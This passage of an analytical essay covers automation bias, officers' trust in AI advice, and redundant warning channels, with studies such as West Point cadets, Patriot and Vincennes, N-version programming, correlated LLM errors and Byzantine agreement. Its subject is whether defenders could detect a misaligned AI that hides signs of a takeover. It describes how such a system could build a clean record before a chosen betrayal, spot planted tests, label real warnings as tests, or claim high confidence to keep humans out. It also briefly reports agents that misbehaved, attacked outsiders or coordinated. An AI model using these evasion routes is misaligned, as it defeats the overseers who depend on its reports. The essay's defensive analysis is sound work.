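Soldiers might behave differently from the public. In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The results below come only from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the algorithm's answer.

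| Result | Trials in the denominator | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to the algorithm's wrong answer | 516 cadet and 1,592 public trials, with right or wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Changed to the algorithm's wrong answer, adjusted for age, sex, AI background and other differences | 870 trials from both groups, with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected the algorithm's correct answer | 516 cadet and 1,592 public trials, with right or wrong advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

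The first two rows describe the same behaviour. The percentages in the first row are about half as large because roughly half the trials in its denominator had correct advice, which nobody could wrongly follow. The second row is more useful to a commander who wants to know what happens when the algorithm is wrong. But it still understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because participants who had already made the same mistake as the algorithm could not change to its answer.

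In both rows, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of their practice answers right compared with 52 per cent for the public. The adjusted model accounts for practice scores, but it still compares two existing groups tested three years apart. The cadets were volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

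The figures for rejecting correct advice need more caution. Kahn and colleagues say they selected cases in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials seems too high for that. The cadets made 2,360 identifications, half of them in the easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice. That gives about 524 trials, close to the 516 in the table. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer may therefore count as having rejected correct advice. Otherwise, if about half of all trials contained correct advice, the figures would mean that both groups rejected it roughly 90 per cent of the time, which is hard to believe.

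Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, though the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in ordinary life. But a misaligned system that had behaved well in its tests would be described the same way, and people would trust it just as much.

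The study did not measure omission errors. Participants always answered before hearing any advice, and those who received none could not revise their answers. The results therefore give some reason to hope that trained officers will question a false alert, but no evidence about whether they would notice a missing one.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Two American air defence failures show both kinds of misplaced trust. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries misidentified two friendly aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people.

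According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the Patriot crews had good reasons to defer to the machine. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default because incoming ballistic missiles leave little time to decide. Training emphasised routine drills over judgement, and crews remembered the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was not in automatic mode, but it misidentified the target and a person confirmed the engagement.

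A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and technical failures, including unsuitable displays, software and operating rules. It would therefore be unfair to blame the deaths on a few credulous operators. The Army relied on its operators to question the machine but had built an organisation that made this difficult.

The Navy had taught its crews to be more sceptical of Aegis, the similar system on the Vincennes. Its training material warned that the equipment for telling friends from enemies might be faulty, and several sailors helped identify each aircraft. Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

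It is less certain whether this was algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say the crew rejected the data from Aegis, but according to the 2024 account, the crew did not seem to recognise it. People can misread a screen under stress without deciding to distrust it. In either case, the correct data had no effect on a crew that expected an attack.

Teaching people to trust machines more, or less, may therefore replace one kind of disaster with another. People also tend to over-rely on models that confirm their beliefs and under-rely on those that challenge them, as Romeo and Conti (2025) point out in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. A system could deceive officials most easily by telling them what they already thought, as GARBO did with Calais. Officials might also doubt an honest system's warning because it was unwelcome.

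### Language models and stubborn users

A pilot can check a computer's message against a gauge, but a doctor who reads a language model's well-argued diagnosis has to find the flaw in the argument.

Early results suggest that expertise does not stop people from relying too much on a machine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians using a leading language model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter and so a weak source for such a figure, reports that wrong AI recommendations reduced the accuracy of physicians trained in AI by 14 to 18 percentage points.

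Older medical software had a similar effect. In Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's review of 74 studies, summarised on the blog Ethical Psychology (2026), wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. Doctors who would make 20 mistakes in 100 cases without the software would make about 25 when given its wrong advice. The increase is relative, so it is not directly comparable with the newsletter's percentage points.

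Doctors in these trials usually face accidental errors. Deliberate manipulation may be no easier to spot, since few participants in the 2025 experiment with manipulative assistants noticed it.

Other research finds that people stick too closely to their own judgment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid participants to judge whether statements were true or false, with help from an AI system that gave the probability that each was true. The probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the statements it rated at 90 per cent were true. When the system was confident, participants who saw its prediction made more mistakes than they would have if they had always agreed with it.

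The researchers traced this mainly to overconfidence. Participants gave about the right weight to the AI's prediction but too much to their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. So a person can check less carefully because of a machine and still underuse its advice.

Refusing good advice is sometimes fatal. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 fighters taking off from aircraft carriers. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the computer sets the angle better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn argues that putting a human "in the loop" creates a false sense of security if nobody has worked out what the human can usefully add.

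Stubborn people who have evidence of their own may reject a false report even from a system with an excellent record. An experienced analyst who has read the intercepts, for example, may refuse to accept a false summary of them, but an official who has seen only the summary has no competing judgement to rely on. Stubborn people may also ignore an honest system that reports the first signs of a takeover, so algorithm aversion protects against false reassurance but also causes people to dismiss some true warnings.

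Agarwal and colleagues found that the best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and give people the rest. This makes sense for fact-checking with an honest, well-calibrated system. In a warning chain, however, a misaligned system could keep people out of any case it chose by reporting high confidence.

### A good record and a chosen moment

Most advice on automation is to match trust to a system's accuracy. This works for ordinary errors, as does checking a random sample of translations, but both methods fail if the system reports accurately until a moment it has selected to report falsely.

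Suppose an agency buys a system and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the system is careless and gets 5 per cent of its reports wrong, a 49 per cent chance that it is sound, and a 1 per cent chance that it is misaligned and waiting for a crisis. Sound and misaligned systems both report accurately for now. The agency checks 100 reports and finds no mistakes.

A careless system would have produced such a record only about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰), so the agency can almost rule out carelessness. A sound system and a misaligned one were equally likely to produce it, so the probability of each roughly doubles, to about 97 per cent for sound and 2 per cent for misaligned. Another million accurate reports would leave the probability of misalignment at about 2 per cent.

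The agency is right to trust the system more with everyday work, because the chance that tomorrow's report contains a careless error has fallen sharply. But the chance that the system will betray the agency in a crisis has risen from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, and no number of accurate reports in quiet times can lower it. Even a perfectly rational official with no automation bias would have this problem.

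Real officials would also become less attentive. The students in Skitka's experiment saw their aid fail 12 times in about an hour and still missed many of its omissions. A misaligned system might not visibly fail until the failure that mattered. Its accuracy would be constant until then, and people in the 1993 experiments noticed the fewest failures when accuracy was constant.

This assumes that the system can wait without making a revealing mistake. The AI agents that misbehaved in 2026 were much clumsier, and a single lie caught early could destroy trust that had taken years to build. Romeo and Conti note that a system's first failure can reduce people's trust considerably. But somebody would have to recognise the failure first, which is less likely after a long run of accurate reports. An early omission could also pass for an ordinary mistake, so reporting it might lead to a software update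 rather than an investigation.

### Training, displays and accountability

Training helps with some errors. Skitka's second experiment used the same flight task with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in pairs. One group received the ordinary instructions, which allowed them to check the aid's output. A second group was told that they must check it. A third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

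Students in the third group followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary instructions. Simply ordering people to check made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction. The students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, and nothing the experimenters tried significantly changed that number. Working in pairs did not help either, even though both members were responsible for watching the instruments.

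If this result holds for intelligence work, a training course could make analysts more suspicious of what an AI system reports without helping them notice what it leaves out. The participants were students who worked for a few hours at most, so years of professional training may do better. The West Point results are consistent with that possibility for false alerts but inconclusive for missing ones.

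Evidence on displays is less consistent. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which people managed uncrewed vehicles with automated advice. A more transparent display helped them judge when to accept the advice, but showing the automation's confidence level did not. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often fail to improve decisions. Technical explanations can overwhelm people, and very simple ones can lead to misplaced trust. The reviewers recommend displays that make users verify the answer themselves.

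According to the prescribing study, which is more pessimistic, the remedies tested so far, including those that encourage checking, have had little success. One reason is that people can ignore a prompt. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings for inattentive drivers. Within five months, the American road safety regulator opened an investigation into the update.

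A stronger design would hide the AI's recommendation until the user had recorded their own judgement, as AI-Rx suggests for doctors. This should make deference harder, since there would be a record of any disagreement. It would work for an intelligence analyst only if somebody supplied the original material. An analyst who forms a view from an AI system's selection of documents has already accepted the system's judgement about what to leave out. Explanations have the same weakness, because a misaligned system would write them too.

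Holding people accountable may not be enough to counter diffused responsibility. When Mosier and colleagues made airline pilots accountable for their performance, the pilots' errors did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. They may have been more conscientious to begin with, in which case an agency could select for that trait more easily than create it.

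Accountability may also make people guard too much against mistaken action and too little against mistaken inaction. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. An officer can expect an inquiry after boarding the wrong ship but has an excuse if no warning arrived, and so has less reason to go looking for warnings.

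None of these experiments tested a remedy against deliberate deception. The experimenters decided when the automation would fail, and the automation could not monitor its users and time its failures for when they were tired or had stopped checking. The 2025 manipulation experiment did use deceptive assistants, but it measured their influence without trying to reduce it. A useful test would give trained analysts months of accurate reports from a system that a human team secretly controlled. The team would then withhold one report and see whether the analysts noticed.

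## Independent channels, checks and fallbacks

Governments receive warnings from satellites, radars, embassies, police forces and human sources, and through several agencies that often distrust one another. They also buy software from competing companies and compare intelligence with allies. To keep defenders uninformed, a misaligned system would have to corrupt all of these channels or explain away the reports from the uncorrupted ones. This is probably the best reply to the rejoinder, but its strength depends on how often the channels fail together.

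### One shared cause

If three channels each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same attack about once in 1,000 attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But a fifth of each channel's misses might have one common cause, such as a language model that all three use to filter reports. That cause alone makes all three miss 2 per cent of attacks. Their other misses coincide in only about 0.05 per cent of attacks, so in total all three miss about one attack in 50, twenty times as many as if their misses were independent. This is a correlated failure, in which several channels fail together because they share a cause.

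Adding similar channels hardly helps. Ten channels that shared the model would still all miss one attack in 50, compared with one in ten billion if they were independent. Replacing one of the three with a channel that doesn't use the model helps much more. Even if the new channel also misses 10 per cent of attacks, all three would miss the same attack only about 0.27 per cent of the time. A mediocre human source independent of the model can therefore be more useful than several excellent systems that depend on it.

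These figures describe accidents. If a misaligned model deliberately suppressed reports of one attack, every channel that depended on it would miss that attack. Defenders would need to know how many channels the model cannot affect, which an organisation chart may not show. Two agencies can buy from rival contractors whose products run on the same model, and a NATO ally's second opinion may come from another copy of Maven.

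### Separate authors, similar mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to get independence by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test of this idea. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program, which decided from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the task with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million test cases and compared its results with those of a program they trusted.

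Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Versions from both universities failed on the same cases, so a shared teacher can't explain the overlap. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working alone go wrong in the same places.

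AI coding agents show a similar pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to agents running on models from several developers, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the original entrance test. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake, which appeared in programs from several agents, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

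Voting still helped a good deal. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group had made, but when two shared a mistake, they outvoted the third. Redundancy is therefore worth having, but calculating its benefit as if the programs were independent would overstate it. Language models have also made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

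### How alike language models are

An intelligence agency that wanted a second opinion would probably ask another company's language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

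Later results support this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote often did not select that answer.

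The problem may be even worse in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by three developers' models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how correlation and accuracy combine. If two checkers each accept a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

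probability that both accept it = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The p² is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the rest comes from shared errors. Some examples show how much each part matters:

| Each checker's error rate | Correlation | Both accept the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 2.7% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

Two of the three channels would have a correlation of 0.18 if a fifth of their misses had a common cause. Gorbett and colleagues measured higher correlations in a test of 15 models, using signals inside each model that indicate whether it treats a statement as true. With one method of reading these signals, errors had a correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But pairing models from different families lowered the share of false claims that both accepted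 only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another method the share rose slightly. As the table suggests, a more accurate checker can help more than one from another family.

Figures for pairs of models can also make a large group look safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, including some of the year's strongest. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2 per cent), about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs predicted. The exact ratio is uncertain because 17 is a small number.

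All these experiments measured unintentional mistakes. Two companies' models might both misread an obscure idiom because they learned from similar text, but that gives them no shared reason to hide a data centre. A model from a second developer may therefore protect defenders better against betrayal than against error. This is a guess, because the experiments did not measure whether misaligned objectives are correlated. Such objectives could be correlated if developers train their models in similar ways or train one model on another's output. In the replays of the Mythos 5 incident, for example, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI attacked outsiders. Separate models could also coordinate if able to exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did.

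### How many traitors a group can stand

Even when most channels are honest, they still have to agree on what they have received. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows when a group can reach agreement if some of its members may lie. It describes generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger.

If one of three generals is a traitor, no rule can guarantee both that the loyal generals will do the same thing and that they will obey a loyal commander. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant then tells the first, "He told me to retreat." The first lieutenant can't tell whether the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders.

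A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the others what order he received, and each then follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the true order still has two votes out of three. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same decision. A group needs at least 3m + 1 generals to cope with m traitors, so more than two-thirds of them must be loyal.

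Ten agencies could therefore withstand three dishonest members. But if four of the ten used the same corrupted model to write their messages, the guarantee would no longer hold, even if all the staff were loyal.

Signatures change the result. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, the second lieutenant can't invent an order to retreat. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can compare them and prove that the commander is the traitor. The loyal generals can then agree no matter how many traitors there are, provided they can reach one another by routes that don't run through traitors. In a government, departments could exchange signed copies of their briefings directly, which would expose a system that gave the energy ministry and the security service conflicting accounts. If the only link between the departments ran through the same system, it could withhold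 the copies.

The result ensures that all the computers use the same information, but not that the information is true, and this limit matters a great deal for warning. If a faulty radar sends the same wrong reading to every computer, they will all agree on it. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommended that a missile-defence system have several radars as well as several computers.

### Two kinds of sensor

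Nuclear early warning goes further by using sensors that work on different physical principles. American satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and radars later detect the missile or its warheads when they rise above the horizon. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, two different information sources must confirm an incoming missile before the United States retaliates, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*.

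The rule works because different things fool each sensor. Reflections from clouds can mislead Russia's warning satellites, which is why Russia watched American missile fields from two directions, as the blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) explained. A radar would not get a missile's echo from a cloud. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook an incoming space object for a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. Space debris has no rocket exhaust for a satellite to detect.

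A month later, a false alarm bypassed both kinds of sensor because it started in a computer that received their data. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a large Soviet attack, and the warning spread through the American nuclear command network. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* recounts that the warning centre contacted the radar sites, which reported no attack. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) describes how officers also checked the satellites and found no launches. Relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time, which made people more sceptical of the warning.

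In June 1980 a computer chip caused another false warning, and bomber crews manned their aircraft, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The defense secretary told President Jimmy Carter to expect more false alerts but said "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, as the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) documents.

The 1979 case supports both sides of the argument about AI. Two independent kinds of sensor gave no protection while officers looked only at a screen downstream of both, where AI now operates in many systems. But the officers could check the screen against the sensors, and doing so exposed the error. They could do this only because people at the radar sites could read their own instruments and answer a telephone.

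On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite reported five American missiles. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from the German research institute bidt, recounts that the report passed all the prescribed checks, so the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to forward it. He judged it a false alarm because he doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles. Petrov was right, but his reasoning depended on a clear idea of what a real attack would look like. Nobody has such a clear idea of an AI takeover, and an officer with the wrong idea could dismiss a real warning just as confidently.

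All these incidents were false alarms, which is the kind of error that dual phenomenology is meant to prevent. The rejoinder is about missed warnings, and requiring two sensors to agree makes those more common. If two independent sensors each miss 10 per cent of attacks and give a false alarm on 1 per cent of quiet days, the choice of rule has these effects:

| Rule | Attacks missed | False alarms |
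|---|---|---|
| Use one sensor | 10% | 1% |
| Both must agree | 19% | 0.01% |
| Either is enough | 1% | 2% |

The American military already varies how certain a missile warning must be according to the threat. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction on missile warning. The instruction requires warnings of a nuclear attack on the United States to be unambiguous. When shorter-range missiles threaten troops abroad, warnings go out as fast as possible, even though more of them will be false, because the troops have so little time to take cover.

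Defenders worried about AI could use both rules at different stages. A report from any one channel would be enough to start an investigation, but defenders would need confirmation from a separate channel before using force. Officers did something similar in response to the October 1979 radar error when they convened a conference to assess the threat.

Hayes notes that the networks for strategic and battlefield warning use the same satellites and some of the same ground stations, so one fault could affect both. CSIS's *Under the Nuclear Shadow* finds that nuclear-armed states increasingly rely on a single set of information systems for both nuclear and conventional crises.

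In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 commitment is more relevant to the rejoinder because it covers the information behind a decision, whereas a president who personally ordered a launch after reading a false AI summary would still have kept to the 2024 agreement.

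### Looking behind the summary

Officers in 1979 checked the sensors because they faced a crisis. An agency could make such checks routine by having an analyst read a random sample of the reports its software discards. If the software discards 10,000 reports a day, an analyst who spends five minutes on each can read about 100 of them. The analyst then has only a 1 per cent chance of seeing any single suppressed report. But if a misaligned system has to suppress three reports a day for a month, the analyst has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

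One full-time analyst would therefore give reasonable protection against a long concealment, provided they recognised the report's importance and the suspect system did not choose the sample.

Another method is to plant fake signs of trouble and check whether they reach the right people. This would soon expose an error-prone system, but a misaligned one that recognised the fake signs could pass every time. Making them more realistic would help, but it would also make accidents more likely.

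The 1979 tape was training material, and a smaller accident followed on 5 March 1980. During a test at a radar site not yet in service, the system matched a simulated target to a real one. According to a record from the National Security Archive, NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, convened a conference on it within about a minute. Staff who plant false warnings therefore need a reliable way to cancel them. This creates a weakness, because a misaligned system could label a real warning as a test.

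AI systems from separate developers can reduce the time this work takes. If two models each pick the 30 most important reports of the day and agree on 20, a person has only 20 disputed reports to read, which takes less than two hours. The agency has to pay for two systems instead of one and keep them from communicating. The person can find important reports that only one model left out, but not those that both left out. The measurements of shared errors suggest that both models would leave out the same important report fairly often.

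Backup communications protect against a different failure, in which a report is sound but doesn't arrive. Hayes describes how the American warning network sent each message by a fast route that might not survive an attack and by a slower one that should. When the fast copy arrived, software discarded the slow one as a duplicate. Comparing the two copies before discarding one would be a simple way to detect tampering on one of the routes. If the data lines failed, operators could read out the information by voice in a set format, which is slow but keeps a machine from summarising it along the way.

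A hotline can give a government evidence from outside its own organization. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1976 on how to send each other urgent messages about nuclear incidents, and a similar line could let rivals ask each other whether they caused an odd event. A hotline costs little compared with a satellite, but a rival has reasons to lie, and an honest answer helps only if the leader receiving it believes it. If both governments used AI to translate the messages, the line would also need human interpreters to count as a separate channel.

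### Keeping people in practice

Most of these checks depend on people who can still do the work themselves. Linguists and analysts are expensive to keep when software does most of their work, and they may lose the skills the checks require.

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, either before or after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these procedures in the three months before the introduction and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. In about one patient in 17, the doctors thus presumably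 missed an adenoma they would have found before.

However, the doctors may not have become less skilled. The study did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction could have differed from those examined before it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also advised caution about blaming AI alone.

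A later trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
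|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. A decline as large as the Polish one would fall just outside the margin of error for both groups, but the two studies counted different kinds of growths. The Norwegian trial was also small, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last period.

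Together, the studies do not establish whether a few months of AI assistance damages a practised skill. Intelligence agencies would use AI for years, and many new analysts would never have worked without it. Those analysts might never acquire the skill in the first place, a risk that neither study could measure.

A unit could find out how much it can still do without AI by switching off its AI tools for a day and trying to produce its usual reports. The American cell of 20 people that matched a cell of more than 2,000 might manage about a hundredth of the work without its software. It would be better to learn this in an exercise, when the unit can still hire people or decide which tasks to drop. Coverage would be poor that day, but leaving the tools on for half the staff would reduce the problem. Occasional exercises may not be enough to preserve skills, and units may also need to work regularly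 without AI.

### Rivals that don't wait

None of these measures is especially difficult, and most cost far less than the systems they would check. The delay they add is a bigger problem than the expense. A state that spends two hours confirming a report may lose to one that acts on it in two minutes, which is why Schlickenmaier warns that slow intelligence services could become obsolete.

Two rival states might both prefer that each check its intelligence reports. But a state that skipped the checks would gain an advantage over one that kept them, so both may skip them. An agreement to check would be hard to enforce, because neither state can monitor how long the other's analysts spend on a report the way arms control inspectors can count missiles.

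A state that skips checks also acts on more false reports, which weakens the pressure to skip them. The American forces that nearly boarded a Chinese ship would have gained nothing by getting there sooner. Speed also matters much less for some decisions. Soldiers under missile attack have minutes, but a ship takes days to cross an ocean, and preparations for a takeover might last for weeks. In the slower cases, a day of checks would use little of the available time, unless the final stage was very fast.

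A sensible compromise is to let fast systems trigger reversible actions, such as waking a minister or moving aircraft to another base, and to require a separate check before irreversible ones. But in wartime, an army that waits an hour for confirmation before striking a mobile missile launcher will sometimes find that the launcher has gone, and commanders who have lost a few targets that way will press for permission to stop waiting.
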